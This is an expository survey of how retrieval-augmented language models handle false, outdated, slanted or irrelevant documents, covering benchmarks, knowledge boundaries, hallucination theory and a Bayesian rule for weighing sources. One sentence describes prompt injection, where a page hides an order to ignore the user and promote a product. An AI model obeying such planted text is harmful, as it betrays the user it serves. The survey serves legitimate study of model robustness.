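# Misleading retrieved documents: why language models need external knowledge and whether they can resist false sources

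## How a model answers from memory and from documents

A large language model is a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next. It answers questions from what it learned in training, which is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights hold many facts but lack many others. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system fetches relevant documents and places them in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Lewis and colleagues introduced the method in 2020, according to *Faithfulness-QA* (2026). *DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all had search modes of this kind by 2025.

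A retrieved document can be wrong, and a model that follows it may wrongly answer a question it would have got right without the document. Researchers have measured this damage in many ways, and their results are hard to compare without understanding how a model produces an answer.

### One question, with and without a document

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the birthplace of Ivan Rybovalov. To answer such a question, a RAG system would first turn it into a query, often by reusing its words, and send the query to a search engine or a document store. Cattan and colleagues followed a typical procedure and took the top ten Google results. They found that the short snippets under each result often left out important information. For a question about when Toyota "first came", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, the dates of different events in the company's history.

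So they downloaded the full pages and cut each into overlapping windows of 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), with a new window starting every 256 tokens. An embedding model then converts the query q and each window w into vectors E(q) and E(w), lists of numbers that lie close together when two texts have similar content. Each window's score is the dot product E(q) · E(w), which is calculated by multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The best-scoring text goes into the prompt. Other systems rank the documents in a fixed collection by the same sort of similarity and keep the top one or five.

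That score doesn't measure whether a page is accurate, so a page that gives the wrong city for Rybovalov's birth matches the query about as closely as a page that gives the right one.

Last, the system assembles the prompt from an instruction, the chosen passages and the question, and the model writes its answer token by token. The text alongside the question is called the context. The weights and the prompt together determine the probability of every token, and no separate mechanism chooses between memory and context.

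Wu and colleagues skipped the search and gave GPT-4o a passage directly, which isolates this last stage. The model answered Simferopol, the correct city, when the Wikipedia passage was in the prompt, but Kharkiv when it had no passage, a setup researchers call a closed-book test. The Kharkiv answer came from the model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it can state from its weights alone. *From Internal Conflict to Contextual Adaptation of Language Models* (2024) notes that such memory can hold misinformation, bias and outdated facts.

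The disagreement between Kharkiv and Simferopol is a knowledge conflict, which *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2023) defines as a discrepancy between parametric knowledge and the information in the prompt. Documents can also conflict with each other. In an example from *ConflictRAG* (2026), a search on vitamin D may return a 2010 guideline of 400 IU a day and a 2020 guideline of 600 to 800. A model's weights can also yield conflicting answers. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites evidence that models often answer the same question differently in different languages.

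### Four kinds of bad document

An accurate document can still mislead a model if it is irrelevant to the question. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023) gives an example in which Meta's Llama-2-13B was asked who plays Jason on the American soap opera *General Hospital*. The model answered correctly on its own, but it answered incorrectly when retrieval supplied an accurate passage about the actor who plays another character, Cooper.

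An outdated document was accurate when it was written, but the facts have since changed. When Cattan and colleagues asked how many countries recognise same-sex marriage, the pages they retrieved gave 35, 37 and 38, depending on when they were written. A model's memory becomes outdated in the same way. In an example from Liu and Roth, the model's memory has Andy Jassy as head of Amazon Web Services, while the document reports that Matt Garman took over in June 2024, so the document is the better source.

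A false document contains a statement that was never true. One page that Cattan and colleagues retrieved gives May 30, 2017 as the release date of the fifth season of *Prison Break*, but the season began on April 4 and ended on May 30. This is an easy mistake to make, and nothing on the page reveals it.

Misleading documents are hardest to define when they are true but slanted. Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Worse than Zero-shot?*, collected Reddit posts about claims by American presidential candidates, looking for posts that distort through framing, omission or biased presentation and rarely contain an outright falsehood. In one example, a model correctly judged a claim to be true, then reversed its verdict after receiving a post about a different period (one text concerned 2010, the other "when COVID first began"), although the claim and the post were compatible. The researchers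 called a post misleading if GPT-4, given only that post, reached the wrong verdict. The label therefore describes a post's effect on a model, and a careful human reader may find little to object to in the post.

These problems need different remedies. A relevance filter can remove the passage about Cooper, and publication dates help with the count of countries. Neither helps with the *Prison Break* page, which is on topic but contains an error that only another source or the model's own knowledge can expose. A sentence-by-sentence fact check might find no errors in the slanted post.

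Disagreement among search results is common, but plain falsehood seems to be rarer. Liu and Roth cite a finding that a quarter of unambiguous factual questions put to Google returned conflicting evidence. Among 458 queries, annotators for Cattan and colleagues found 62 conflicts due to outdated information and only 5 due to misinformation. The team picked queries prone to conflict, so these counts don't show how often such conflicts occur in ordinary searches. They suspect that search engines push misleading pages out of the top ten. Researchers who want many false documents mostly make them by editing a true text to introduce an error, which produces a "counterfactual document". Zeng, Gupta and colleagues object that such edits are often crude. If an edit changes the number in a sentence about how much the film *Titanic* earned, for example, a human reader with no other source would also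 be misled.

"Misleading document" here means a relevant document that supports a wrong answer, whether someone planted it or made an honest mistake, and whether it is false, slanted or out of date. This excludes the passage about Cooper and also prompt injection, in which a page contains hidden instructions to the model, such as an order to ignore the user and recommend a certain product. Prompt injection is a different problem because it changes the model's task and need not involve any false claim about the world.

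### Why "robust" needs a target

Suppose a passage states that the moon is made of marshmallows, and a user asks what the moon is made of. The faithful answer, which follows the supplied document, is marshmallows, while the factual answer, which is true whatever the document says, is rock. The two answers are the same when the document is true, but when it is false, no single answer can be both faithful and factual.

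Benchmarks differ on whether a model should follow its context or give the correct answer. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025), whose title is the source of the marshmallow moon, uses 4,900 problems to measure whether models stick to their context. Some of the contexts contradict common knowledge, and the model must follow them to score, "even when that context is flawed", in the words of *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests that includes the benchmark. Models often fall back on common sense instead, which *HalluLens* (2025) reports as a weakness. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) would score the same reply as a success, because it asks for the correct answer whether or not the context is correct. A developer could therefore raise a model's score on one of these tests by making it worse at the other.

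Neither test is mistaken, because users want different things. A lawyer who asks what a contract provides wants its terms, however odd, while a nurse who asks for the maximum dose of a drug wants the right dose, even if the retrieved leaflet contains a typing error. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) builds this difference into its experiment by keeping the question and the context fixed and changing only the user's instruction. In STRICT mode, the model must answer according to the context. In TRUTH mode, it must treat the context as possibly misleading and put factual correctness first. The paper's system starts from a prior probability that it should favour the context, set at 0.9 in STRICT mode and 0.3 in TRUTH mode.

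Other papers set further targets, so calling a model "robust" means little unless the target is named. The paper with the *General Hospital* example calls a model retrieval-robust if relevant context improves its performance and irrelevant context does not hurt it. This definition does not specify what should happen when relevant context is false. In *Towards Context-Robust LLMs*, Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) want a model to point out a contradiction and give both answers, so that the user can choose. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) uses pairs of contexts that ideally differ only in the key information. The model should answer when that information is present and abstain (decline to answer) when it is missing. Even a true answer can then count against the model, because it may have come from memory.

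### Model right or wrong, document right or wrong

If the document contains some answer to the question, there are four cases, because the model's own answer and the document's answer can each be right or wrong. Zeng, He and colleagues give a simple example in which the model is right on its own. Asked what Sacramento is the capital of, it answers California, while a false context gives Harding County. The other two rows of the table, in which the model is wrong on its own, use Rybovalov's birthplace, a question Wu and colleagues also tested with a passage edited to read Sevastopol.

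| Closed-book answer | Document | Example (model against document) | A faithful answer is | Desired behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | California, California | True | Give the shared answer |
| Wrong | Right | Kharkiv, Simferopol | True | Follow the document |
| Right | Wrong | California, Harding County | False | Keep the closed-book answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Kharkiv, Sevastopol | False | Abstain |

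The rows differ in which answer is true, but the model isn't given that information. In each of the last three rows, it has only a disagreement between its own answer and the document's. A model that always follows the document, or always keeps its closed-book answer, will fail where the opposite policy is right. Wu and colleagues therefore insist on testing with both true and false documents, because a model could get a perfect score on false documents alone by ignoring everything it receives. GPT-4o did follow the document that named Sevastopol, replacing one wrong city with another.

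Huang and colleagues average a model's accuracy given true contexts and its accuracy given false contexts. The first can reach 100%. They argue that the second cannot exceed closed-book accuracy, because a false context does not help a model answer a question it could not answer closed-book. A model with 60% closed-book accuracy could thus score at most 60% with false contexts and (100 + 60)/2 = 80% overall. This limit is reasonable, but a false context can sometimes help. When Wu and colleagues changed the birthplace in a passage to the absurd "Simpsonsopolis", GPT-4o answered Simferopol, the true city, which it had failed to produce closed-book. The made-up name or the rest of the passage may have given the model a clue.

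The bottom row gives abstention as the ideal, but few tests enforce it. *Divide-Then-Align* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It sorts questions by whether the model can answer them from its weights and whether the retrieved passages contain the right answer. If neither holds, it trains the model to reply that it does not know. It marks down even a correct answer in that case, on the grounds that rewarding a lucky guess encourages guessing. However, the passages may simply lack the answer, which is easier to recognise than a passage containing a plausible wrong one.

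### Counting the answers that a document spoils

The damage that misleading documents do lies in the third row, and the natural measure of it is the share misled:

share misled = (questions answered right without the false document and wrong with it) ÷ (questions answered right without it)

Wu and colleagues define context bias as the probability that a model answers wrongly when the context is wrong but its closed-book answer, given without the document, was right. This includes wrong answers that don't come from the document. When only its closed-book answer was correct, Meta's Llama-3 switched to the document's answer 52.9% of the time and gave a third answer 26.3% of the time. Its context bias was therefore about 79%, whereas counting only switches to the document's answer would give 53%.

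The share of questions on which a model is misled is calculated only from those it can answer from memory. Identifying these takes more than one attempt, because a model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Sun and colleagues sample several answers and require the proportion of correct ones to pass a threshold. Zeng, He and colleagues ask each question three times, and count it as known if all three answers are right and as unknown if all three are wrong. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model, this gave 1,391 known questions and 5,587 unknown ones, so the share misled would cover only about a fifth of these questions.

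Studies also differ in the baseline they use, which can mislead readers. In an invented example, a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with no document, 90 with true documents and 27 with false ones, and those 27 all come from the original 60. The false documents misled the model on 33 of the 60 questions it could answer alone, or 55%. Accuracy fell by 33 points from the closed-book baseline, but by 63 points from the baseline with true documents. The extra 30 points come from questions the model could answer only with a true document. Losing those answers harms the user, but it is not evidence that the false documents overrode answers the model could have given alone.

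Zeng, Gupta and colleagues use the no-document baseline. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) instead measures robustness as the fall in exact-match accuracy (the share of answers that match the reference word for word) after adding 30% distracting passages to the retrieved material, so its baseline already includes documents. Any fall in accuracy is also a net figure. When a bad document leads a model to the right answer, as "Simpsonsopolis" did, that gain offsets a loss elsewhere, so the share of answers misled is larger than the fall in accuracy.

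## What models do not know, and what retrieval adds

The share misled covers only questions that a model can answer on its own, so it depends on where the model's knowledge ends. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey by Li and colleagues, formally defines this boundary.

### The knowledge boundary

People can ask for a fact k in many ways. Let Q(k) be the set of all question-answer pairs (q, a) that express k, and let T(k) be the small subset that a tester tries. P(a | q) is the probability that a given model produces the right answer a to the question q. The model passes the test for that wording if this probability exceeds a threshold ε.

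Li and colleagues draw three boundaries, each inside the next. The outward boundary encloses the facts that the model gets right on every wording in T(k). The parametric boundary encloses those it gets right on at least one wording in Q(k), and the universal boundary encloses everything that humans know and can put as a question with an answer. This yields four types of knowledge, where K is the set of all facts:

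- Prompt-agnostic known knowledge, which the model gives under every tested wording: {k ∈ K : P(a | q) > ε for all (q, a) ∈ T(k)}
- Prompt-sensitive known knowledge, which some wording brings out and some tested wording does not: {k ∈ K : P(a | q) > ε for some (q, a) ∈ Q(k), and P(a | q) < ε for some (q, a) ∈ T(k)}
- Model-specific unknown knowledge, which humans have and no wording gets from this model: {k ∈ K : P(a | q) < ε for all (q, a) ∈ Q(k)}, with Q(k) not empty
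- Model-agnostic unknown knowledge, which nobody has: {k ∈ K : Q(k) = ∅}

(The last formula is a little awkward, since the survey introduces K as the set of what humans know.)

Suppose the fact being tested is that F. W. Taussig was Jacob Viner's doctoral advisor, and ε is 0.5. A hypothetical model gives "Taussig" a probability of 0.8 after "Who was Jacob Viner's doctoral advisor?" but only 0.3 after "Under whom did Jacob Viner write his thesis?" The fact is in the weights, but a tester who tried only the second wording would record it as missing. Trying more wordings helps, but no number of failures proves that every wording would fail. Tests therefore measure the outward boundary and only approximate the parametric one.

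The wording of a prompt can greatly change how often a model declines to answer. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the benchmark's 1,000 short factual questions when given only the question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch began adding a line to the prompt that calls the exercise a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Across the models it retested, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%, although the models' weights were the same in both runs.

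A false document is another change to the prompt, and Li and colleagues class facts that a model knows but gets wrong when given misleading context as prompt-sensitive known knowledge. The share misled counts these facts. For model-specific unknown knowledge, the model has no correct memory to lose, and the document is its only source.

Researchers mostly measure uncertainty to locate the boundary of a model's knowledge without an answer key. They look at the probabilities of the model's words, compare several answers to the same question, ask the model how confident it is, or train a small classifier on its internal activations. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, also automate the choice of questions. Their program learns by trial and error to write questions for a target model and computes the entropy of each reply, −Σ P(w) log P(w) over the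 vocabulary. Entropy is low when one word has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many words. The program's reward is the size of the change in entropy from one reply to the next, because Wang and Lu expect a sharp change near the boundary.

They also tested entropy as a detector on three existing sets of answerable and unanswerable questions. The score averaged accuracy on the answerable questions with the rate of flagging the unanswerable ones, so a method that never flagged anything could reach at most 50. Entropy scored between 66.6 and 70.2, while the best other method on each set scored between 61.5 and 63.1. The gain is modest, and the models were small, with 6 or 7 billion parameters. Entropy also can't detect confident errors, because it is low for them, as it is for answers the model knows. Other studies use such signals to decide whether a model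 should rely on its memory or on a document.

### Where the gaps come from

A model's weights contain nothing from after its training cutoff. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff reported for any model they tested. For example, Enrique Lores replaced Alex Chriss as chief executive of PayPal on 1 March. Without search, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 24 of 103 open questions about such changes (23.3%), which the researchers treat as an estimate of how much a model can infer. The effective cutoff can also be earlier than the official one. Li and colleagues cite a finding that Meta's Llama 2, with training data up to 2022, tended to answer with facts from 2019.

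Models also know little about specialist fields, because developers train them mostly on broad public text. The survey cites studies in which ChatGPT gave wrong biomedical advice and misstated the law. The gap is clearest for private facts, such as a hospital's patient records or a company's contracts. These are absent from the training data unless someone leaks them, so the model can only learn them from a document.

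Most of the evidence concerns rare facts. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022; formally published in 2023) reports that Kandpal and colleagues (2022) found models more accurate on questions whose subject and answer occur together more often in the training text. The paper also introduced the PopQA dataset. Mallen and colleagues sampled facts of 16 types, such as a film's director or a person's occupation, from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as subject, relation and object. They turned the facts into about 14,000 questions with a hand-written template for each type. They used the monthly views of a subject's Wikipedia page as a convenient proxy for how often the web discusses it.

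The study tested ten models without giving them any documents, from one with 1.3 billion parameters up to OpenAI's GPT-3, and accepted any reply that contained a correct answer word for word. GPT-3 scored 35% overall, and GPT-Neo 20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, scored 25%. On the 4,000 least popular questions, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo scored 15%, the 20-billion-parameter one 16% and the strongest GPT-3 19%. Larger models did better on questions about popular subjects but hardly better on obscure ones. Accuracy also depended on the type of fact, partly because models can guess some answers. A name often suggests a nationality, and "red" is a reasonable guess for a colour.

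*Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (Yuan, Pan and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison with 31 models released by the end of 2023, including GPT-4, and again found a wide gap between the most and least viewed subjects. Dates and numbers were harder than names, while the subject area made less difference. *PhantomBench* (2026) treats it as well established that false answers are concentrated on rare facts.

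Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a statistical reason for it. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nothing else in the data predicts. A question is a "singleton" if it appears with an answer exactly once among N training examples, and the singleton rate sr is the number of singletons divided by N. By an estimator that Alan Turing devised, the share of observations seen once approximates the chance that the next one is entirely new. If 20% of the examples are singletons, then about 20% of future birthday questions will concern people whose birthday was not in the data, and the model can only guess among 365 dates. The theorem states that, with probability of at least 99%,

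error rate ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays, and δ measures miscalibration, a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training data. With a billion training examples, the two middle terms each subtract about half a percentage point, so a singleton rate of 20% implies errors on about 19% of questions if δ is zero. The singleton rate indicates how much is missing from the training data, but the model need not fail on the singletons themselves.

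The theorem assumes error-free training data, and real data would make matters worse. However, it applies to base models, which have had only the first stage of training. A model that replied "I don't know" whenever it lacked a fact would avoid these errors, but its δ would be large. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) by Kalai and Vempala, which presents an earlier version of the argument, notes that the argument gives no statistical reason for errors on facts that appear several times in the data. It therefore does not explain invented references to books and articles, a notorious kind of error.

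Later training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". If a wrong answer also loses no points, guessing always has a better expected score than abstaining.

### How much current models answer from memory

Language models have few gaps in common knowledge. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) gave five commercial models from 2025 or earlier 200 multiple-choice questions on widely known facts, and all five scored between 98.5% and 99.5% without search.

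Harder questions separate the models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 expert-level questions on 42 topics, such as the heating value of coal coke. They instructed each model to answer only if confident and gave it no tools. If c answers are correct, p partly correct, i incorrect and a are abstentions, then

accuracy = c ÷ (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

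net score = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

The benchmark subtracts as many points for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so guessing raises a model's expected score only when the model is more likely right than wrong. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 81% and 64%. Only three of 36 models had a net score above zero.

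Accuracy has risen fast since then. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, later recorded 57% for GPT-5.5 and then 67% for Claude Fable 5.1 on the original questions. In October 2026 it removed the questions that had become too easy. On the revised set, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon first for net score, with 54 to Fable's 46.

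Fable's net score of 46 implies that it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, which is roughly two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Carbon's hallucination rate of 11%, together with its net score, implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. It gave a partial answer or none to the rest. So Fable has more knowledge in its weights, but Carbon is much better at holding back when it doesn't know the answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. But a model that knows little can also have a low rate. On the earlier question set, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest, 1%.

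SimpleQA Verified covers more everyday topics, such as politics, sport and music. Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The people who built these tests chose questions that models found hard, so a score of 70% doesn't mean that a model lacks the answers to 30% of the questions users ask.

### What search adds

Search helps most when a model's weights cannot contain the answer. With its own web search, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 93.5% on the facts that changed after February 2026. Walters and colleagues then gave the same stored search results to Luna and six configurations of open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), and accuracy ranged from 85.8% to 95.4%. These figures exclude abstentions. The highest score came from gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small model, so the amount a model had memorised mattered little when the right page was available.

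Pathirage and Srijomkwan also tested their five models on 200 questions about news from 17 and 18 November 2025, with and without each vendor's search tool. The benefit of search varied greatly. Scores without search overstate what the models knew, because the models could choose among four answers. When they did answer without search, they were right 69% to 79% of the time about events that were presumably not in their training data.

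*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) provides a third comparison. It describes Google's FACTS suite, which includes one test of answering from memory and another of answering with search. Hacks/Hackers published scores for three leading models of late 2025 in *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. The two tests use different questions, so the difference between a model's scores doesn't measure how much search helps it.

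| Test | Model | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts changed after February 2026 (Walters and colleagues) | GPT-5.6 Luna | 23.3% | 93.5% |
| News of November 2025 (Pathirage and Srijomkwan) | GPT-5 mini | 37% | 83% |
| | Grok 4 Fast | 24% | 83% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 59% |
| | Mistral Small | 39% | 42% |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19% | 26% |
| FACTS, separate question sets (Hacks/Hackers) | Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
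| | GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| | Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6% | 73.2% |

In the FACTS rows, the best and worst models are 46 points apart when answering from memory but only 11 points apart with search. *LiveNewsBench* (2026), however, tested 13 models and two commercial search services on recent news and found accuracy from 11% to 90%, partly because some models didn't follow the instructions for calling the search tool. Claude 3.5 Haiku's weak results in the table may have a similar cause, since the test passed its first reply through a second step that could have turned an answer into an abstention.

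A model can also give an outdated answer when the right page is available through search. When asked whether Alex Chriss ran PayPal, Luna searched once, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the outdated claim. Walters and colleagues found outdated answers in 6.4% of cases where a model read only the search snippets, compared with 1.3% where it opened and cited a page. On 50 claims about sport, Google's gemma-4-31b endorsed the outdated version 14 times when it had to find the page itself, and never when the prompt included the page.

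Even then, some models gave the old answer. The researchers estimated which football club a model favoured at each layer of its computation. When two of the three models they examined made this error, the correct club named on the page was ahead at first, but the remembered club overtook it in the final layers.

### When to retrieve

Retrieval can also make a model wrong on questions it would have answered correctly from memory. Mallen and colleagues showed this on PopQA by placing one Wikipedia paragraph before each question, chosen by either BM25, which matches words, or Contriever, which compares embeddings. With Contriever, a GPT-Neo model with only 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 without retrieval, and GPT-3 itself gained 7 percentage points. The gain came from questions about less popular subjects, while on popular ones memory alone did as well or better.

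The breakdown for GPT-3 with Contriever shows gains and losses separately. The figures in brackets are the proportion of cases where the retrieved paragraph contained a correct answer.

| | Right with retrieval | Wrong with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Right closed-book | 24% (0.83) | 10% (0.14) |
| Wrong closed-book | 17% (0.88) | 49% (0.11) |

The 7-point gain is the difference between the 17% of questions where retrieval corrected a wrong answer and the 10% where it made a right answer wrong. GPT-3 answered 34% of the questions correctly without retrieval, so it lost about 29% of those correct answers when retrieval was added. In most of those cases, the retrieved paragraph didn't contain the answer. The 29% therefore mainly measures bad retrieval and provides little evidence about the effect of false documents.

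Mallen and colleagues used this to design a simple rule called Adaptive Retrieval, which retrieves documents only if the subject's popularity is below a threshold. For each type of fact, they chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on development questions. The best version combined Contriever with a method in which GPT-3 writes its own background passage. It reached 46.5% accuracy, 5.3 points above the best policy that treated all questions alike. The rule could also halve the cost of running GPT-3. It did little for models under 10 billion parameters, which needed retrieval for nearly every question.

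This result comes from 2022 models and template questions whose answers rarely change. Later work has also found the link between popularity and recall, but popularity is a clearly flawed rule for deciding when to search. PayPal is a popular subject, so a model following the rule would answer from memory and name the wrong chief executive. The rule also gives no protection against false pages on rare subjects, where the model would rely on retrieval and has the least knowledge for checking what it retrieves.

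Vendors now commonly let the model decide whether to search. In tests by Pathirage and Srijomkwan, GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast chose well, searching on at least 90% of the news questions but only 1% of the common-knowledge ones. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions, although it got 38 of those 39 right. The models' choices depended partly on how the questions were worded. More than half of the news questions contained a cue such as a year or the word "recent". On questions without such a cue, the two better models' scores for searching when needed fell from about 0.84 to below 0.6, on a scale from −1 to 1.

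Newer models also skip needed searches. *BlindToChange* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran no search on 58.5% and 56.5% of its questions about "demises", one kind of change. When Gemini did search, it was right 80.5% of the time. At a high effort setting, GPT-5.4 searched on 97.5% of these questions and was the most accurate model tested, so the low-effort failures came largely from not searching.

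### Retraining and editing the weights

A developer could instead put the missing facts into the weights. Full retraining moves the cutoff forward, but facts keep changing, and Mallen and colleagues found that larger models gained little on rare ones. Kalai and colleagues cite a finding that further training on a small set of new facts first lowers the rate of false answers and later raises it. When Yuan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it did consistently better with facts it had already learned than with facts that were new to it. Editing changes only selected weights to replace a particular fact, so someone must first identify the fact that is wrong. Retrieval needs no change to the weights, and an operator can correct a document in a minute, keep private files out of the model and show the user where an answer came from. However, retrieval slows answers (a retrieved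 paragraph nearly doubled the response time of one 6-billion-parameter model in the PopQA tests) and makes them depend on whoever wrote the document.

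## What argument and proof establish about false documents

It is close to true that a model cannot detect a falsehood in a document about a matter it knows nothing about, but this depends on conditions that real systems often don't meet. However capable the model is, it has nothing to compare the document against, so its answer seems to depend entirely on whoever wrote the document.

### One document, two worlds

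Suppose a user asks when a village museum opened, and the only document in the prompt gives 1931. Perhaps the museum did open in 1931 (world A), or perhaps it opened in 1934 and the page's author made a mistake (world B). The argument needs three premises:

1. The model's weights are the same in both worlds, because nothing in its training data depended on the opening date.
2. The prompt is the same in both worlds, down to the last character.
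3. The weights and the prompt together fix the probability of every answer.

The model must then answer 1931 with the same probability p in both worlds, and 1934 with the same probability q. It fails to give the right answer with probability 1 − p in world A and 1 − q in world B. Since p + q cannot exceed 1, the two failure rates add up to at least 1. A model that always follows the document is always right in world A and always wrong in world B, while a model that chooses between the two years by coin toss fails half the time in each. A model that abstains avoids the false answer in world B but fails to give the true one in world A. A larger model or a better instruction can change p and q, but their sum still cannot exceed 1.

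The argument holds however likely each world is. If pages like this one are right 90% of the time, a model that follows them will be right 90% of the time, and no other policy does better. So the argument shows that the model can't get its error rate below that of the pages unless it abstains, which means giving up true answers too. It doesn't show that a model should distrust documents on unfamiliar matters. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), which develops a theory of how to weigh memory against context, predicted that its method would bring no gain on questions where the model does not know the answer, and its experiments found none.

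### Where the premises fail

The first premise holds only if the model knows nothing that bears on the claim, which is uncommon outside private records and very obscure facts. A model that cannot answer the question may still have relevant knowledge. It might not recall when the museum opened but know that its founder was born in 1940. GPT-4o could not name Rybovalov's birthplace from memory, yet it did not accept "Simpsonsopolis".

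The second premise fails if the false text contradicts itself. Suppose the page gives 1931 as the opening date and later describes the museum's fiftieth anniversary in 1984. Someone who changed one date but overlooked the other left a clue that an accurate page would not contain. But a careful forger would remove the clue, and an honest mistake may not produce one.

Sources also differ in reliability, and a false page is more likely to come from a poor one. *Don't Pick a Winner* cites two answers that were faithful to the retrieved pages, but one page was a joke in a forum thread and the other was a satirical article. Anyone who knew where the text came from would have discounted it. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) notes that most standard forms of RAG treat retrieved passages as exchangeable, so they don't take differences in reliability into account.

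Comparing documents is another way out. If other people have written about the museum independently, world B should contain some pages that give 1934. The model must still make good use of the disagreement, and small models often don't. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, altered passages after retrieval and gave them to a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B. The rate at which the system was fooled was 0.4% with no corrupted passage, 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. (An earlier version of the experiment had accidentally included a corrupted passage in its clean baseline, so the zero figure comes from a rerun.)

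Finally, a model that can search again can look beyond its first prompt, for example for the museum's own site or an old newspaper report. Those searches will probably return different pages in the two worlds. People can do this even in tests set in invented worlds, where they have no prior knowledge. The original argument applies again only if everything the model can reach is the same in both worlds, as when every page about the museum copies the same mistaken leaflet.

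### How far a document should move the model

Outside the extreme case, the model has some confidence in its own answer and some reason to trust the source. Bayes' rule combines the two. Suppose the only possible answers are X and Y, the model gives X a probability c, and a document supports Y. Let r be the probability that the source is right, and assume that its errors are independent of the model's. Then

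P(Y | the document supports Y) = (1 − c)r ÷ [(1 − c)r + c(1 − r)]

Suppose a model is 80% confident in X, and a source that is right 90% of the time says Y. The two terms are 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 for Y and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for X. Y is now 69% likely, so the model should change its answer. If the source is right 70% of the time, the terms are 0.14 for Y and 0.24 for X. X falls from 80% to 63% but remains the better answer.

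A second document has a similar effect if it is independent of the first. Each one multiplies the odds of Y against X by r/(1 − r).

| Evidence for Y, with 80% initial confidence in X | Odds of Y to X | Probability of Y |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| One source, right 90% of the time | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| One source, right 70% of the time | 7 to 12 | 37% |
| Two independent sources, each right 70% of the time | 49 to 36 | 58% |
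| Two copies of one source, right 70% of the time | 7 to 12 | 37% |

Two mediocre sources can therefore justify a change of answer that neither justifies alone. A copy adds no evidence, because it would repeat the original whether the original was right or wrong, so X stays at 63%. Web pages often copy each other, so the number of pages that agree is a poor guide to the number of independent sources.

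For a single document, Y becomes more likely than X when (1 − c)r > c(1 − r), which simplifies to r > c. The model should therefore accept the document's answer only if the document's reliability exceeds the model's confidence in its own. If the model has no idea which of the two answers is right, c is 50%, and it should accept the answer of any source that is right more than half the time. The rule also holds with more than two answers, if both the model's doubt and the source's errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. But a person who plants a falsehood will choose a wrong answer that seems plausible, so those errors won't be spread evenly.

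The rule also requires calibrated confidence, so the model must be right on 80% of the questions where it is 80% confident. If it is right on only 60% of them, it should follow the source with 70% reliability, because the correct terms are 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 for Y and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for X. An overconfident model would use 80% instead and wrongly reject the document.

*Don't Pick a Winner* similarly concludes that there is a better policy than always favouring memory or always favouring context. As an invented example, suppose the documents are right 80% of the time, and the model is 95% reliable on half of the questions and 55% reliable on the other half. Always following the document gives 80% accuracy, and always following memory gives 75%. Choosing whichever is more reliable for each question gives (95 + 80)/2 = 87.5%.

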